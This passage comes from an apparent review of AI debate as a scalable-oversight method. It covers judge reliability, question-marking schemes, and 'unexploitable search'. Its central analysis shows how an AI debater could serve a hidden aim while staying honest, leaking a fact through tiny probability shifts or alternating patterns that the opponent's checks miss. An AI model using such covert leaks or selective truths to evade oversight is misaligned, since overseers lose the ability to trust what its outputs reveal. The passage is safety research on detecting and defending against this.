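The condition may be far too strict. Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that a small fraction of all possible questions can include every question relevant to the one in dispute. In a debate about a drug, for example, Bob could mark every question about that drug, and Alice could not win. Dai argued by analogy with computer programs and wasn't sure how well the analogy applied.

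Irving identified a different problem with the choice of μ. Suppose μ describes the questions people normally face, and they get 1% of them wrong. Trained debaters may end their debates on very strange questions, which could all fall within that 1%, so people would get every one of them wrong. If μ instead describes the questions that trained debaters actually reach, developers can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

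Bob's set of marked questions is also too large to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The organisers would test Cliff on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to let him decide as the debate went along.

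### Choosing among true claims

Even if a debater says nothing false and the judge makes no mistakes, the debater can still choose which true things to say. *Unexploitable search*, also from the institute's 2025 work, gives the example of an AI that offers sound advice on experiments but consistently fails to mention what the researchers have overlooked. Each piece of advice may earn a high reward. Buhl and colleagues also noted in a footnote that debate might miss a paper whose claims are true but subtly misleading.

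*Unexploitable search* proposes a game to make the choice among good answers random. Bob secretly marks some answers as bad, and Alice then gives an answer. Bob wins if he marked her answer and can produce an unmarked one that is about as good. When 100 answers are equally good and Bob marks one, Alice does best to choose at random, since she then loses only 1% of the time. She can't consistently favour answers that serve some other aim. A critic objected that this might push a harmless Alice into giving harmful answers half the time. The reply was that harmful answers should be rare among the possible ones, and that the game mainly has to stop many separate choices from serving the same hidden aim.

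In September 2026, Holland and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically. Alice has a task objective, Φ, such as winning the debate, and a latent objective, Ψ, which can be any other effect of the exchange. She tries to maximise

Φ + λΨ,

where λ says how much she cares about the latent objective, but considers only strategies whose expected score on the task is at least γ. If just one strategy scores that well, the latent objective changes nothing. The more good strategies there are, the more freedom she has.

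Their analysis of the 2023 protocol uses Q, which is either 1 or −1, to represent the hidden fact that Alice's shifted probabilities reveal. In the bridge example, Q could represent whether neglected maintenance caused the damage. Ψ is the number of bits of information about Q in the judge's view of the debate. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount, Δ, if Q is 1 and subtracts it if Q is −1.

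With the paper's constants, and K (the computation's sensitivity to small errors) equal to 1, any shift below 1/2,400 keeps Alice's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's own chance of giving her answer. Suppose every honest probability is 50% and she shifts them all by 1/2,500, either all up to 50.04% or all down to 49.96%. After 6.25 million steps, the number that come out as 1 will average 2,500 above or below half, while chance typically moves the total by about 1,250. Someone who counts the 1s can guess Q correctly about 98% of the time, although Bob had no good reason to challenge any single step.

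In general, the information revealed about Q grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the shift and T is the number of steps, until little about Q remains unknown. Alice can therefore reveal the same amount in a quarter of the steps by doubling the shift. But large shifts make her lose the debate, because Bob objects when her figure differs from his estimate by at least 1/300. She can't both win reliably and reveal Q quickly, but in a long debate she can keep the shifts small enough to win and still reveal Q.

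Holland and colleagues' remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. With a window of 278 steps, he can catch a shift of 1/2,500, and Alice then wins at most one time in 150. With a window of 10,000 steps, he can catch shifts of 1/15,000 or more, so she would need about 225 million steps to reveal as much as before. An honest Alice with a correct claim is guaranteed a 3/5 chance of winning, down from 2/3. The check works only against shifts in a constant direction. If Alice reversed the direction at every second step, the average would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still work out Q. Holland and colleagues do not claim to have stopped every kind of disclosure.

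The theorem has less bearing on manipulation than the bridge example suggests. Alice's shifts reveal the truth about Q, so they leak information instead of planting a false belief. A human judge is unlikely to notice a change of 0.04 percentage points, and the formula doesn't measure whether she interprets it correctly. Holland and colleagues also keep the oracle, which no choice of evidence can sway because its answers are independent of one another. They show that honest debate can still serve a hidden aim, but they didn't test whether trained models would use it that way.

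Still, their result matters for what a proof of the honest-equilibrium claim would achieve. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, but an agent that does this may still choose which correct answers to give to suit its own aim. The older claim about HCH was that its answers would serve a person's aims. Theorists replaced this with correctness, which is easier to define, but a debate protocol can guarantee correctness without showing that the system serves anyone. Holland and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers assess what a debate reveals as well as whether its verdict is right.

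### Evidence about the judges

In a call for research proposals, UK AISI openly relies on human judgement, describing scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". The call, which draws on a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell, includes the question of whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to more confident raters.

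There is less evidence on whether people deserve this reliance. *Confirmation Bias*, a paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues presented in January 2026, reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods help people. According to the paper, the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so the earlier successes are weak evidence about judges who know less than the debaters on every point.

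In May 2026, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, went further, arguing that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Buhl, Pfau and Irving had also worked on the 2025 safety case, which limited the agent to AI research partly because they expected people to be less biased there. In the new paper they openly revised that expectation for part of the field. Alice's habit of ending every debate on 91 illustrates the paper's further claim that training pressure concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

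Human judgement also enters above the bottom of the tree, when sub-claims are combined. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify the rule for combining them. Their example is a majority vote among papers. But if 60 of 66 supporting papers use the same flawed dataset, the majority is much weaker evidence than it looks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may not work on such research tasks because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

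Researchers have therefore stated the premise about human judgement openly and narrowed it, but they have tested it very little. Li and colleagues' call to relax its black-box version hardly shields it from refutation. Researchers could shield it without saying so, however, when they have to estimate the human error rate, ε. Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could increase ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then reduce it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing". This would show how much human error a useful system can allow for, but not whether people are wrong more often than that.
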